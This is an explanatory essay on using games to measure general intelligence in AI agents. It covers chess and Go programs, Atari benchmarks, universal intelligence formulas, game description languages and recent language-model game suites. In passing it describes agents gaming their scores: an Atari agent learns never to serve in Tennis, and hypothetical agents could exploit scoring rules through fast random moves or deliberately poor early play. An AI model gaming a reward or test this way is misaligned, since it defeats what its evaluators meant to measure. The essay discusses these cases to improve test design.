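# Games as tests of general intelligence in artificial agents

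## What a game score can and cannot show

Games have served as tests of machine intelligence since the early days of computing. Alan Turing considered chess an important subject for the new field, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program was arguably the first to use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The idea of measuring intelligence with games is older, and *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) cites work on it from 1907.

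For much of that history, the test was a single game. In this century, researchers have increasingly combined many games into one test, called a game suite, to try to measure general ability, meaning whatever lets a program do well across many different tasks rather than just one. They disagree about which games a suite should include and what to record besides the final score. Some doubt that any suite could measure general ability.

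### Agents, environments and games

An agent is a program that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. In chess, the agent observes the board position and picks a move. In the arcade game Space Invaders, it observes the picture on the screen and picks a joystick position. The environment is everything the agent interacts with. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) include in it whatever follows from each action, such as an opponent's reply, and the rules that determine the agent's reward. A reward is a number the environment returns, and the agent's goal is to maximize its total reward. Space Invaders gives points for every ship the player shoots, whereas a chess program may get nothing until the game is won or lost. An episode is one complete play of the game.

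"Game" is harder to define. Schaul and colleagues adapt a definition by the game scholar Jesper Juul, in which a player exerts effort, feels attached to the outcome and can negotiate the consequences. They drop those conditions because a definition that assumes such a player would assume what the test is supposed to find out. In their version, a game is a formal system of rules with a variable outcome that can be expressed in numbers. Some outcomes count as better than others, and an agent can influence the outcome by acting on full or partial knowledge of the state of play. This definition covers chess, where the player can see everything, and Battleships, where the player starts out knowing almost nothing. It also covers things that few people would call games, such as a maze with a reward at the exit.

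### Why games are convenient

Games are appealing as tests largely for practical reasons. A game comes with a score, so researchers don't have to invent a measure of success, as they would for a robot that tidies a kitchen. Because designers want beginners to make progress and experts to still find a challenge, the same game can also distinguish among weak agents and among strong ones.

Games are also fast and cheap, and many are free. Schaul and colleagues reported in 2011 that a computer could run a couple of hundred games per second of a research version of Super Mario Bros, or millions of simple board games per second. Physical robots, by contrast, break and have to operate in real time. Card games, flight simulators and puzzle games make very different demands on a player, and Schaul and colleagues suggest that virtually every human cognitive task has a related game.

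Clear rules, an unambiguous score and endless practice also help engineers build a program that masters one game and can do nothing else. Most tasks outside games lack these features. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), a history of games research at Google DeepMind, points out that the real world "doesn't come with scores and rule books".

### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 over six games. Until then, people had to some extent treated chess as a "representative measure of both human and computer intelligence", a phrase quoted in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019). Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) cites the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell, who in 1973 listed what chess demands of people: search, memory, complex perception, planning and several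 kinds of learning. It seemed reasonable to conclude that a machine could not play great chess without these abilities.

IBM's own account, *Deep Blue*, credits the chess computer's success to brute force, with 32 processors evaluating 200 million positions per second. Grandmasters also advised the engineers, who built chess knowledge into the hardware. In IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov*, Murray Campbell of the IBM team explains that the improved machine could detect more patterns in a position and assign values to them.

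According to Schaul and colleagues, once a program could play chess well, nearly all commentators concluded that playing chess did not require intelligence. They regard this as moving the goalposts, because people stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a program has it. Chollet answers that chess skill is evidence of intelligence in people because of how they acquire it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general capacity for learning. Deep Blue's engineers did the learning and built the result into the machine, so its skill at chess was not evidence that it had that capacity.

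AlphaGo is a harder case, because DeepMind's Go programs did learn. In 2011 Schaul and colleagues wrote that computers were nowhere near the best human Go players. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself, and AlphaZero then mastered chess, shogi and Go with a single algorithm. It was no longer possible to object that humans had programmed the skill in. Chollet argues that practice, like built-in knowledge, can produce skill without intelligence. If a simulator supplies unlimited games, a program can become highly skilled by training on a dense enough sample of the possible situations, but its skill won't extend beyond the situations that sample covers. He noted in 2019 that he knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games.

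Both companies claim wider benefits. IBM credits Deep Blue with advances in financial modelling and drug research, and Moufarek and Bolton trace AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, back to the Go programs. These claims may well be right, but they concern ideas that engineers reused in later projects, while AlphaGo itself only played Go.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

If a win at one game is weak evidence of general ability, one remedy is to use many games and forbid tailoring to any of them. The standard example is the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets an agent play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, wanted tasks that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble problems an agent might meet in practice, and made by an independent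 source. Researchers who write their own tests tend to write ones that suit their methods. The Atari catalogue met these conditions, with more than 500 games that commercial studios had made for human customers.

In every game, the agent receives the screen as a grid 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. The reward is usually the change in score from one frame to the next. The console ran at 60 frames per second, and a modern computer can emulate it about a hundred times faster.

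To guard against tailoring, Bellemare and colleagues followed a rule from machine learning that a method should never be judged on the data used to adjust it. They tuned their methods on five games, then tested them on 50 others drawn at random from the 123 that met some simple conditions, such as having a single-player mode and their own Wikipedia page. One method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the unseen ones.

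The test games were "unseen" in the sense that the researchers hadn't used them to design the method. The agent still played 5,000 practice episodes of each game before the 500 that counted. A good result therefore supports the claim that the learning method works across Atari games, but not that a trained agent can play an unfamiliar game without practice.

Even a plain score can mislead. Bellemare and colleagues compared their learning agents with trivial ones, such as one that presses buttons at random and one that repeats a single action. The learning agents beat the trivial ones in 40 of 55 games. In Tennis, though, the best policy was never to serve, because the agent then lost no points.

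The platform became popular. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) credits it with pushing the field towards more generally competent agents. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still lists it, alongside newer suites in which agents play through language.

### DQN and the human-normalised score

In February 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues presented an agent called the deep Q-network, or DQN, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. The result made Atari famous among AI researchers. DQN is now a historical system, but its design shows what researchers of the time meant by a general agent.

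DQN is a neural network that takes in the four most recent frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and puts out one number for each available action. The number, called a Q-value, estimates how much reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action and plays as well as it can afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of 0.99 per step. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest number, though early in training it mostly acts at random in order to explore. Learning consists of making the estimates agree with one another. After an action, the agent has a reward in hand and a new screen in front of it, so it can form a better-informed estimate:

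target = reward received + 0.99 × (highest Q-value on the new screen)

The training procedure then nudges the network so that its earlier estimate moves towards the target.

Procedures of this kind had tended to be unstable with neural networks, partly because consecutive frames are so similar. Mnih and colleagues had the agent store its last million frames and learn from random samples of them, a technique they call experience replay. They also computed the targets with a second copy of the network that they updated only occasionally, so that the targets did not shift every time the main network was adjusted.

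Mnih and colleagues ran DQN on 49 games with the same network design and settings. It beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball destroys the wall from behind. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, described DQN as the first demonstration of a general-purpose agent of its kind. The word "general" applies to the method, because Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, using about 38 days' worth of play on that game alone.

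To summarise results across games, they needed a common scale, because Atari scores are not comparable. In the earlier experiments by Bellemare and colleagues, one agent averaged 3,365 points at the shooting game Zaxxon and 10 at Boxing, and these figures alone do not reveal which game it played better. The usual solution is the human-normalised score, which sets random play at 0% and a chosen human reference, the human baseline, at 100%:

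human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Suppose random button-pressing earns 100 points in a game, a human earns 1,100 and the agent earns 600. The agent gained 500 points over random play and the human gained 1,000, so the agent's score is 500 / 1,000, or 50%. Dividing 600 by 1,100 would give 55%, but that would credit the agent with points that random play also earns. The scale has no upper limit, so an agent with 2,100 points would score 200%. An agent that does worse than random play would score below zero.

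Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. They counted a score of 75% or more as broadly human-level, which in the example means 850 points or more, and DQN reached that level on 29 of the 49 games. The percentage depends on which human is chosen, and averaging percentages over many games raises further problems.

### From scores to ability

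A table of human-normalised scores records how an agent performed on certain games. People who cite it usually want to infer how the agent would do at tasks nobody has tried it on. The dispute over games as tests is mostly about that inference.

Bellemare and colleagues drew their 50 test games at random from 123, so the average result on the 50 is a fair estimate of the average on all 123, just as a random poll is a fair estimate of an electorate. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) call this content validity, meaning that the test items are a sample from a universe the tester cares about. But hardly anyone cares about these 123 Atari games for their own sake, and a random sample of them doesn't support conclusions about chess, let alone about running a warehouse.

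To get further, one has to assume that the scores reflect some underlying quality that would also show itself elsewhere. Psychologists call this assumed quality a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms, but anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as academic ambition. The investigator therefore collects more evidence. Correlations with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale would support the anxiety explanation, while little or no relation to career aims or social class would weaken the ambition explanation.

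*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The paper uses intelligence as an example of a quality that nobody can measure directly. If an intelligence test has low construct validity, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Some benchmarks do seem to be mislabelled. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that one supposed test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

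Game suites face the same difficulty. DQN's results fit two hypotheses about equally well: that it was a broadly capable learner, and that its method suited fast games with frequent rewards. The second would also explain why it did so badly at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must plan a long way ahead before scoring anything. Even very high scores on more fast games with frequent rewards could not have shown which hypothesis was correct.

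## The view that agents should be tested on a sample of all possible games

Bellemare and colleagues could generalise from 50 Atari games to 123 because they had drawn the 50 at random. Some researchers want to apply the same reasoning to every game that a computer could run, by testing agents on a random sample of them. An agent's average score would then estimate how well it does at games in general, and critics could no longer object that the testers had picked a convenient set of games.

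Such a test would also be hard to prepare for. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu et al., 2018) describes a car-racing competition that ran for more than five years. The entries got faster, but they contained more and more engineering specific to that game. Nobody can tailor an agent to games that don't exist until the day of the test, and if a set of games leaks, the testers can draw another. The testers also don't have to decide in advance which abilities make up intelligence. If memory or planning helps in many games, agents that are good at it will score higher.

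There are infinitely many possible games, so a "random sample" of them is undefined until someone specifies how likely each game is to be chosen.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed an answer. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

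- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and assigns a probability to each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward in the same way.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
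- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Σ (sigma) means that the terms for all the environments are added together, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, and each extra bit of complexity halves that weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment 1/1,048,576, so the simpler one counts 1,024 times as much. A score of 0.01 in the 10-bit environment therefore adds about ten times as much to an agent's total as a perfect score of 1 in the 20-bit environment.

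Some such scheme is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight without the weights adding up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want their test to reward agents, on average, for applying Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but objects to using Occam's razor to set the weights.

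Schaul and colleagues defend giving the most weight to the simplest games, though this may still seem perverse because those games presumably need the least intelligence. They argue that complex games are far more numerous, so together they still carry substantial weight. They also doubt that a mathematical genius who can't tie his shoes has general intelligence. A game with a short description can also be very hard to play well, as Go is.

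Deep Blue scores low under the formula. It gets a very high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other environment. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. That agent would be very bad at chess, but it would learn simple regularities in a great many environments and so score higher than Deep Blue.

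Nobody can calculate the score, because it depends on the shortest program for each environment. No general method can find that program, because some programs run forever and no general procedure can identify all of them. The formula also leaves out the time an agent takes, so an agent that needs a million years per move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly.

### Making the measure practical

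Schaul and colleagues set out to turn the definition into a test that somebody could run. They replace the set of all computable environments with games that always end and have a bounded score, and they replace Kolmogorov complexity with a quantity that a tester can calculate or estimate:

K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ)

Here l(μ) is the length of the game's description, which need not be the shortest possible one, and τ(μ) is the expected computing time for one episode. If the logarithm is to base 2, doubling the computing time adds as much complexity as one extra bit of description. A game with a 100-bit description that needs 1,024 units of time therefore has a complexity of 110. If the game includes an opponent, the opponent's program and computing time count too, so chess against Deep Blue is more complex than chess against a beginner's program.

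The agent gets a fixed amount of time for each game. Schaul and colleagues considered giving it unlimited time and adjusting its reward for the time it used, but an agent could exploit that rule by making random moves very quickly.

The agent's budget covers a learning phase, in which rewards don't count, and then an evaluation phase. The agent decides when to switch to evaluation, and it can't switch back. The game then restarts, and the agent's score is its average reward over the episodes it completes after the switch. If it never switches, it scores zero.

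Letting the agent choose when to switch means that its early experiments and failures don't affect its score. If the testers averaged over all attempts instead, an agent would lose points for experimenting early on, so the test would favour overcautious play. If they measured improvement, an agent could do well by deliberately playing badly at first. The arrangement also suits very different kinds of program. One that reasons without learning can switch immediately, while one that evolves its strategies by trial and error can use most of the budget on quick practice games and then enter the best strategy it has found. The game restarts at the switch because an agent could otherwise switch just before a win it saw coming and then stop playing.

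Finally, the testers estimate the infinite sum by sampling. They draw games with probability proportional to 2^(−K(μ)) and average the agent's scores. A 10-bit game is drawn 1,024 times as often as a 20-bit one, so the scores need no further weighting. The testers can stop at any time, and the estimate gets more accurate the longer they continue.

### Game description languages

Drawing games at random requires a language in which to describe them. A game description language is a formal language for writing the rules of many games, together with an interpreter that turns each valid description into a playable game. An ordinary programming language is unsuitable because almost no random program would sensibly accept actions and return observations and rewards.

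Schaul and colleagues want such a language to be expressive, compact and meaningful. Expressive means that it can describe a wide variety of games, including those with chance, hidden information or several players. Compact means that descriptions are short and many random strings are valid games. Meaningful means that as many of the games as possible are neither trivial nor impossible, so that skilled players get better results than unskilled ones.

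These aims conflict to some extent. The Game Description Language (GDL) of Stanford University's General Game Playing competition can describe any finite, turn-based game without chance or hidden information. But according to *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* (2020), it has no built-in functions, so each description has to define the board and even arithmetic from scratch. This keeps human knowledge about games out of the language but makes descriptions longer. Schaul and colleagues report that Tic-Tac-Toe takes two pages in GDL and six lines in Ludi, a language that covers only certain board games. According to *Ludii* (2019), enlarging the Tic-Tac-Toe board from 3×3 to 4×4 means adding or changing many lines of GDL. The extra length is only a nuisance for most purposes, but it changes the score in a test that weights games by the length of their descriptions.

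### What researchers have built

The Stanford competition ran from 2005 to 2016, according to *Regular Games* (2025). Agents had to play games that their programmers had not seen. According to *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019), they typically received the rules 30 to 120 seconds before play and had 5 to 30 seconds for each move. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) describes two of the winners. ClunePlayer, which won in 2005, derived a simplified model of each game from its rules. CadiaPlayer won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 by choosing its moves with Monte Carlo simulation, which plays out many partly random continuations to see which moves tend to end well. Schaul and colleagues objected that giving agents the rules favours reasoning over learning from experience.

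Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the theory and used random programs as environments. They generated the programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction for producing random values. In each cycle the program reads the agent's actions and writes a reward and an observation. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They also ran every program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

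Legg and Veness gave most of their agents 10,000 samples per test. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order they had expected. From lowest to highest score, these were random play, an agent that only tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning (the family of methods to which DQN belongs), and MC-AIXI, which builds a model of its environment and plans ahead. The result shows that researchers can run such a test and get sensible scores. It is weaker evidence that the scores measure intelligence, because the expected order came from the same theory of learning and planning as the test.

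The General Video Game AI competition, which started in 2014, described its games in a language designed for simple arcade games. Each description lists the game's objects, the effects of collisions between them, and the conditions for winning and losing. In the planning contests, the agents didn't see this description but could simulate the consequences of their actions, and they had 40 milliseconds to choose each action. The organisers tested them on ten hidden games with five levels each and prepared new games for every event.

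In every game, the organisers ranked the agents by how often they won, then by score, then by time. The top ten received 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points. This system favours agents that do well across many games. An agent that comes third in all ten games gets 150 points, more than the 125 for one that comes first in five and outside the top ten in the rest. YOLOBOT, which won four of the eight single-player planning contests that Perez-Liebana and colleagues list, used one search method for games without chance and another for games with it.

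An agent could win the contest without playing the games well, because the top-ranked agent on each game received 25 points even if every agent played it badly. The best agents rarely won more than about 50% of the time on the competition sets. Variants of two standard planning methods struggled to win more than 25% of the time across the full collection of more than a hundred games, and in one experiment giving an agent up to 30 times as much computation helped only marginally. Most improvements to the agents worked in some games and not in others. When researchers altered the conditions, for example by making the simulations inaccurate, YOLOBOT did very badly and the simple sample agents ranked highest. Another team edited the games to lure agents away from the best strategy, and the rankings again differed markedly from those of the competition. The rankings were not arbitrary, though,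 since a few agents did better than others under nearly all the noisy conditions.

The competition also had a learning track without simulations. In 2018 the organisers ran DQN on this track for comparison. It scored 61.5 on a hidden level that closely resembled a training level, but −1 and 0.3 on two other hidden levels of the same game.

### Language models and generated games

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapted the same collection for language models. The model receives the rules in English and the current position as a grid of text characters, then names an action. In the standard set-up, it doesn't see earlier positions or moves. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, played 540 levels across 118 games and won 10.27% of the time. Li and colleagues then tried nine models on six games, with five attempts at each of five levels. The table compares the win rates of two of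 the stronger models with those of OLETS, the planning program that won the first competition in 2014.

| Game | Gemini-3-flash | DeepSeek-r3.2 | OLETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 80% | 28% | 100% |
| Boulderdash | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Escape | 96% | 60% | 68% |
| RealSokoban | 4% | 24% | 0% |
| Sokoban | 68% | 56% | 24% |
| Zelda | 76% | 64% | 76% |

None of the nine models won a single game of Boulderdash, which combines falling rocks, fast enemies and large levels. Stronger models are now available, so these results don't show what current models can do. The comparison with OLETS is also uneven, because only OLETS can simulate the future and only the language models are given the rules. Li and colleagues point out that the description language allows an endless supply of new games, but they ran their tests on the existing collection, which includes many imitations of arcade or independent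 games.

Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had OpenAI's o1 model write rulebooks for 1,000 new two-player games and then program them, at a cost of $1,162. They trained an opponent for each game by self-play and removed games that crashed, went on too long or needed too much computation. To make sure that a good player could win, they saved copies of the opponent at four stages of its training, had the copies play one another, and kept the game only if one copy beat another more than 80% of the time. This left 126 games. In each, the language models played against the weaker copy from the most lopsided pair.

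The resulting benchmark, gg-bench, has a model play each game 30 times, given the rules and a list of legal moves. Four models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won between 7.4% and 9.5% of their games. Three reasoning models won more often: o3-mini 31.1%, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o1 36.3%. All seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. o1 lost most of the games it had invented, so a model can create a test of this kind without being good at it.

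### Are most random games meaningless?

One objection is that most randomly chosen games will be bad tests. Schaul and colleagues reply that bad games do little harm, because every agent fails at the impossible ones and every minimally competent agent learns the trivial ones. The ranking of agents therefore depends on the interesting games.

That is right about the ranking, but the differences between agents' scores may be too small to measure easily. If 98 of every 100 games are impossible, one is trivial and one is interesting, every competent agent will score between 1% and 2%, and testers will need an enormous sample to tell two similar agents apart. The actual proportion of interesting games may also be low. Legg and Veness found that programs of fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, while many of those with 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them.

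Testers can filter the games first. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe a method that keeps a game if strong agents do much better at it than weak ones. It produced mostly interesting games, though some had lost their central challenge, for example because an enemy couldn't hurt the player. If a game requires an ability that no existing agent has, all the agents will do equally badly and the filter will discard it, even though it might be just what a test of future agents needs. Filtering can also distort the mixture of games. In gg-bench, it raised the share of number games from 20.3% to 36.7% and cut combat games from 31.1% to 9.4%, probably because combat rules are harder to program correctly.

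Schaul and colleagues' reply doesn't cover games that are neither trivial nor impossible but separate agents for an uninteresting reason. Legg and Veness discuss a related test with small, randomly connected environments, in which people did no better than a simple form of Q-learning. They suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. A defender of universal tests could answer that a measure without human bias shouldn't guarantee that humans come out ahead. Even so, few people would conclude from this result that such a simple algorithm is as intelligent as a person.

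### Do the weights depend on the language?

The more serious objection is that the weights in Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score depend on the choice of programming language. An environment's weight is set by the length of the shortest program for it, which varies between languages, and every extra bit halves the weight. Suppose a maze takes 10 bits and a card game 20 in one language, and the lengths are reversed in another. The maze then counts 1,024 times as much as the card game in the first language and 1/1,024 as much in the second. Legg and Hutter argued that the choice of language hardly matters, because any general-purpose language can simulate any other with a translator program, so a change of language adds at most the translator's length to an environment's complexity. A few hundred extra bits are negligible for a string of a trillion irregular digits, but they can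 drastically change the weights of environments with short programs, which dominate the score.

Hutter himself later helped show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call the measure "entirely subjective". They describe an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to no reward forever, and they pick a language that gives this environment 99.9% of all the weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, every agent that makes the right first choice then scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. With similar constructions, they prove that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the test use the same language, can score close to the minimum when the test uses a different one. They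 also prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum in some language.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these languages are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a "natural" one that a test could use instead. A tester could require a language with a short translator to and from some reference language, but then somebody has to choose the reference language. A 2010 attempt to rank languages by how easily they simulate one another failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

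Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols in their language and swapped the order of reward and observation, and their experiments gave qualitatively the same results. This is mildly encouraging, but they tested only variants of a single language, and they acknowledge that others need testing. Leike and Hutter's theorems concern the worst case and don't show that two sensible languages would give different results. Finding out would require running the same agents on samples from several independently designed languages.

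The results of Li and colleagues suggest that different weightings of the games could rank agents differently. Averaged over the six games in the table, Gemini-3-flash and OLETS both won 54% of the time. If Boulderdash counts double, OLETS leads by 54% to 46%, and if Sokoban counts double, Gemini-3-flash leads by 56% to 50%. The weights matter less when one agent is better at nearly every game, and they wouldn't matter at all if it were at least as good at every game. But Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens across all computable environments, a result similar to the no-free-lunch theorems. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes a rival for doing something else.

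The testers therefore have to choose which games matter most. Legg and Veness suggest that a more elaborate language could imitate the real world, so that each kind of challenge would come up about as often as it does in life, though they admit it would be far harder to develop. Schaul and colleagues suggest holding several competitions, each in a language with a different bias. The games in gg-bench largely depend on what o1 tends to generate. Testers could also sample only games that people make, which would let human designers and players decide how much each kind of game counts.

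## The view that agents should be tested on the games people make

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose testing agents on a sample of the games people make, as an alternative to universal intelligence. They would draw the sample from what they call the Multiverse of Human Games, which contains every game that people could design and other people could enjoy, together with how likely each is to be created and to spread. On this view, an agent approaches human-level general intelligence to the extent that it can learn a representative sample of these games as well as a typical person with the same playing time.

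### Games as small versions of life

The argument starts with why people play. Children invent goals and rules, such as not stepping on cracks. Primates, crows and whales play too, which suggests that play evolved as practice for real problems. Ying and colleagues add that human cultures preserve this kind of practice in games. Strategy games involve planning and managing resources, and hidden-role games involve deception. If people design games as small versions of the challenges they face, the full range of games should require the abilities people need in life.

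Testing agents only on games that people enjoy also excludes most of the meaningless games found among random programs, because people rarely enjoy a game that is trivial or impossible.

Cognitive scientists had already made a related case for using games to study people. *Using games to understand the mind* (Allen, Brändle and colleagues, 2024) argues that games are intuitive and fun, so researchers can use them to observe the behaviour of many more participants, in richer settings than ordinary laboratory tasks. Kelsey Allen, Samuel Gershman and Thomas Griffiths co-wrote both papers. But a game that reveals how people think may not measure the same thing in a program, which may play it completely differently.

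The weakest step in the argument is probably the inference that if people enjoy a game, it prepares them for life. A phone game can become very popular because it passes the time on a train. Some important human activities are also hard to turn into games, such as raising a child, which takes years and has no score. Ying and colleagues cite research that links playing games to better attention and spatial reasoning. That supports the claim that games exercise these abilities, but it doesn't show that games cover everything people need.

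### How the AI GameStore makes its games

Commercial games are awkward to use as tests because licences restrict them, they run on many different engines, and a model's training data may include them. Ying and colleagues therefore built the AI GameStore, a system that rewrites popular games as small browser games.

The candidates were the Apple App Store's top 100 games in each of five categories in 15 countries, 7,500 entries in all, and the top 500 independent games from the PC games shop Steam. Only games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5 were kept. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored each game's suitability. A suitable game could be played within a few minutes, could be written in a simple JavaScript graphics library, had a measurable result and didn't need much specialist knowledge, a condition that ruled out poker. This left 100 games.

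Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a new version of each game from a description of the original. Every version had to have keyboard controls, a pause function, several levels of increasing difficulty and a score that rises as the player makes progress. The model also wrote a script that tried different actions, and it fixed the bugs the script found. Then a person played the game and told the model in ordinary language what to improve, until the game resembled the original and was reasonably engaging. This took 4.7 rounds of feedback on average, and the whole process took about half an hour per game. People can also ask for variants with new rules, so one original can yield many test games. Ying and colleagues published ten of the games and kept the other 90 private to make it harder for developers to train on them.

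Finally, three of the authors rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it requires each of seven abilities: visual processing, spatial-temporal coordination (precise, well-timed moves), memory, planning, physical reasoning, social reasoning and world-model learning (discovering unexplained rules by playing). A game based on Water Sort, in which the player pours coloured liquids between tubes, requires planning. One based on Angry Birds requires physical reasoning, because the player has to predict where a bird will land.

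### How people and models scored

Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people online. Each person played ten randomly assigned games for 120 seconds each, so the human baseline for each game is the median of about 11 players. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each played every game three times.

The models were too slow to play in real time, so the software paused the game after every second of play. At each pause, the model received the game's description, recent screenshots, its latest actions and its own notes. It then updated the notes and chose its actions for the next second, which was divided into five slots of 0.2 seconds. After 120 turns, it had played for two minutes of game time, like the human players, but this typically took 12 to 18 times as long in real time.

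The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 8.5% of the human median, and the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant. The models scored less than 1% of the human median on roughly 30–40% of the games and between 10% and 30% on most of the others. They beat the median player at a few easy games that reward carrying out a simple strategy quickly.

The 8.5% is a geometric mean, the hundredth root of the product of the 100 scores. Ying and colleagues chose it so that a few enormous scores wouldn't dominate the result. Because a single zero would make the product zero, they counted any score below 1% as 1%. A model that scored 25% on 65 games and failed completely at the other 35 would have a geometric mean of 8.1%, close to GPT-5.2's result, and an ordinary average of about 17%. With a minimum of 0.1% instead of 1%, its geometric mean would fall to 3.6%. The exact figure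 depends on a fairly arbitrary choice, although the models were far behind people under any of these calculations. Unlike the human-normalised score used for Atari, this measure doesn't subtract the points that random play would earn.

### What the models found hard

Ying and colleagues concluded that memory, planning and world-model learning were the models' main weaknesses. In a later analysis, they grouped the games by the ability each one requires most.

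| Main demand | Games | Models' average (% of human median) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5 |
| Spatial-temporal coordination | 38 | 8.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
| World-model learning | 3 | 4.2 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4 |
| No single main demand | 29 | 4.7 |

The low averages for planning, world-model learning and social reasoning are based on eight games in total. Memory has no average because no game requires it more than all other abilities. A model that fails a game involving memory may therefore be failing at something else the game requires. Scores fell as games required more abilities at once, which could mean that models struggle to combine abilities or simply that such games offer more ways to fail.

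The raters agreed fairly well. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.81 overall but only 0.56 for the ability they rated least consistently. But they judged what a game demands of people, and a model may find different things hard. In the Water Sort game, GPT-5.2 kept attempting pours that the rules forbid. This may reflect a failure to learn the rules, or a failure to read the screen, since models sometimes mistook a half-full tube for an empty one. A player who misreads the screen also can't plan well.

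*DiG-bench* (2026) tested the diagnosis more cleanly by keeping the games the same and changing only whether the model was given the rules. It used 70 games whose rules the player normally has to discover, each of which at least one person had beaten on a first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of them without the rules and 69 with them. At least for that model and those games, almost all the difficulty lay in working out the rules.

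### Casual games, short play and pauses

Ying and colleagues chose the AI GameStore's games because they were popular and easy to convert, whereas Bellemare and colleagues chose their Atari test games at random. An average score on the AI GameStore therefore does not estimate the average across the Multiverse of Human Games. Most of the games are casual ones that people can learn almost instantly, and nobody plays for more than two minutes. Most of the computer-controlled characters are too simple to test whether a player can reason about what others believe. Ying and colleagues acknowledge all these limits and call the present version a first step. They plan to add games that take hours and games in which several agents interact.

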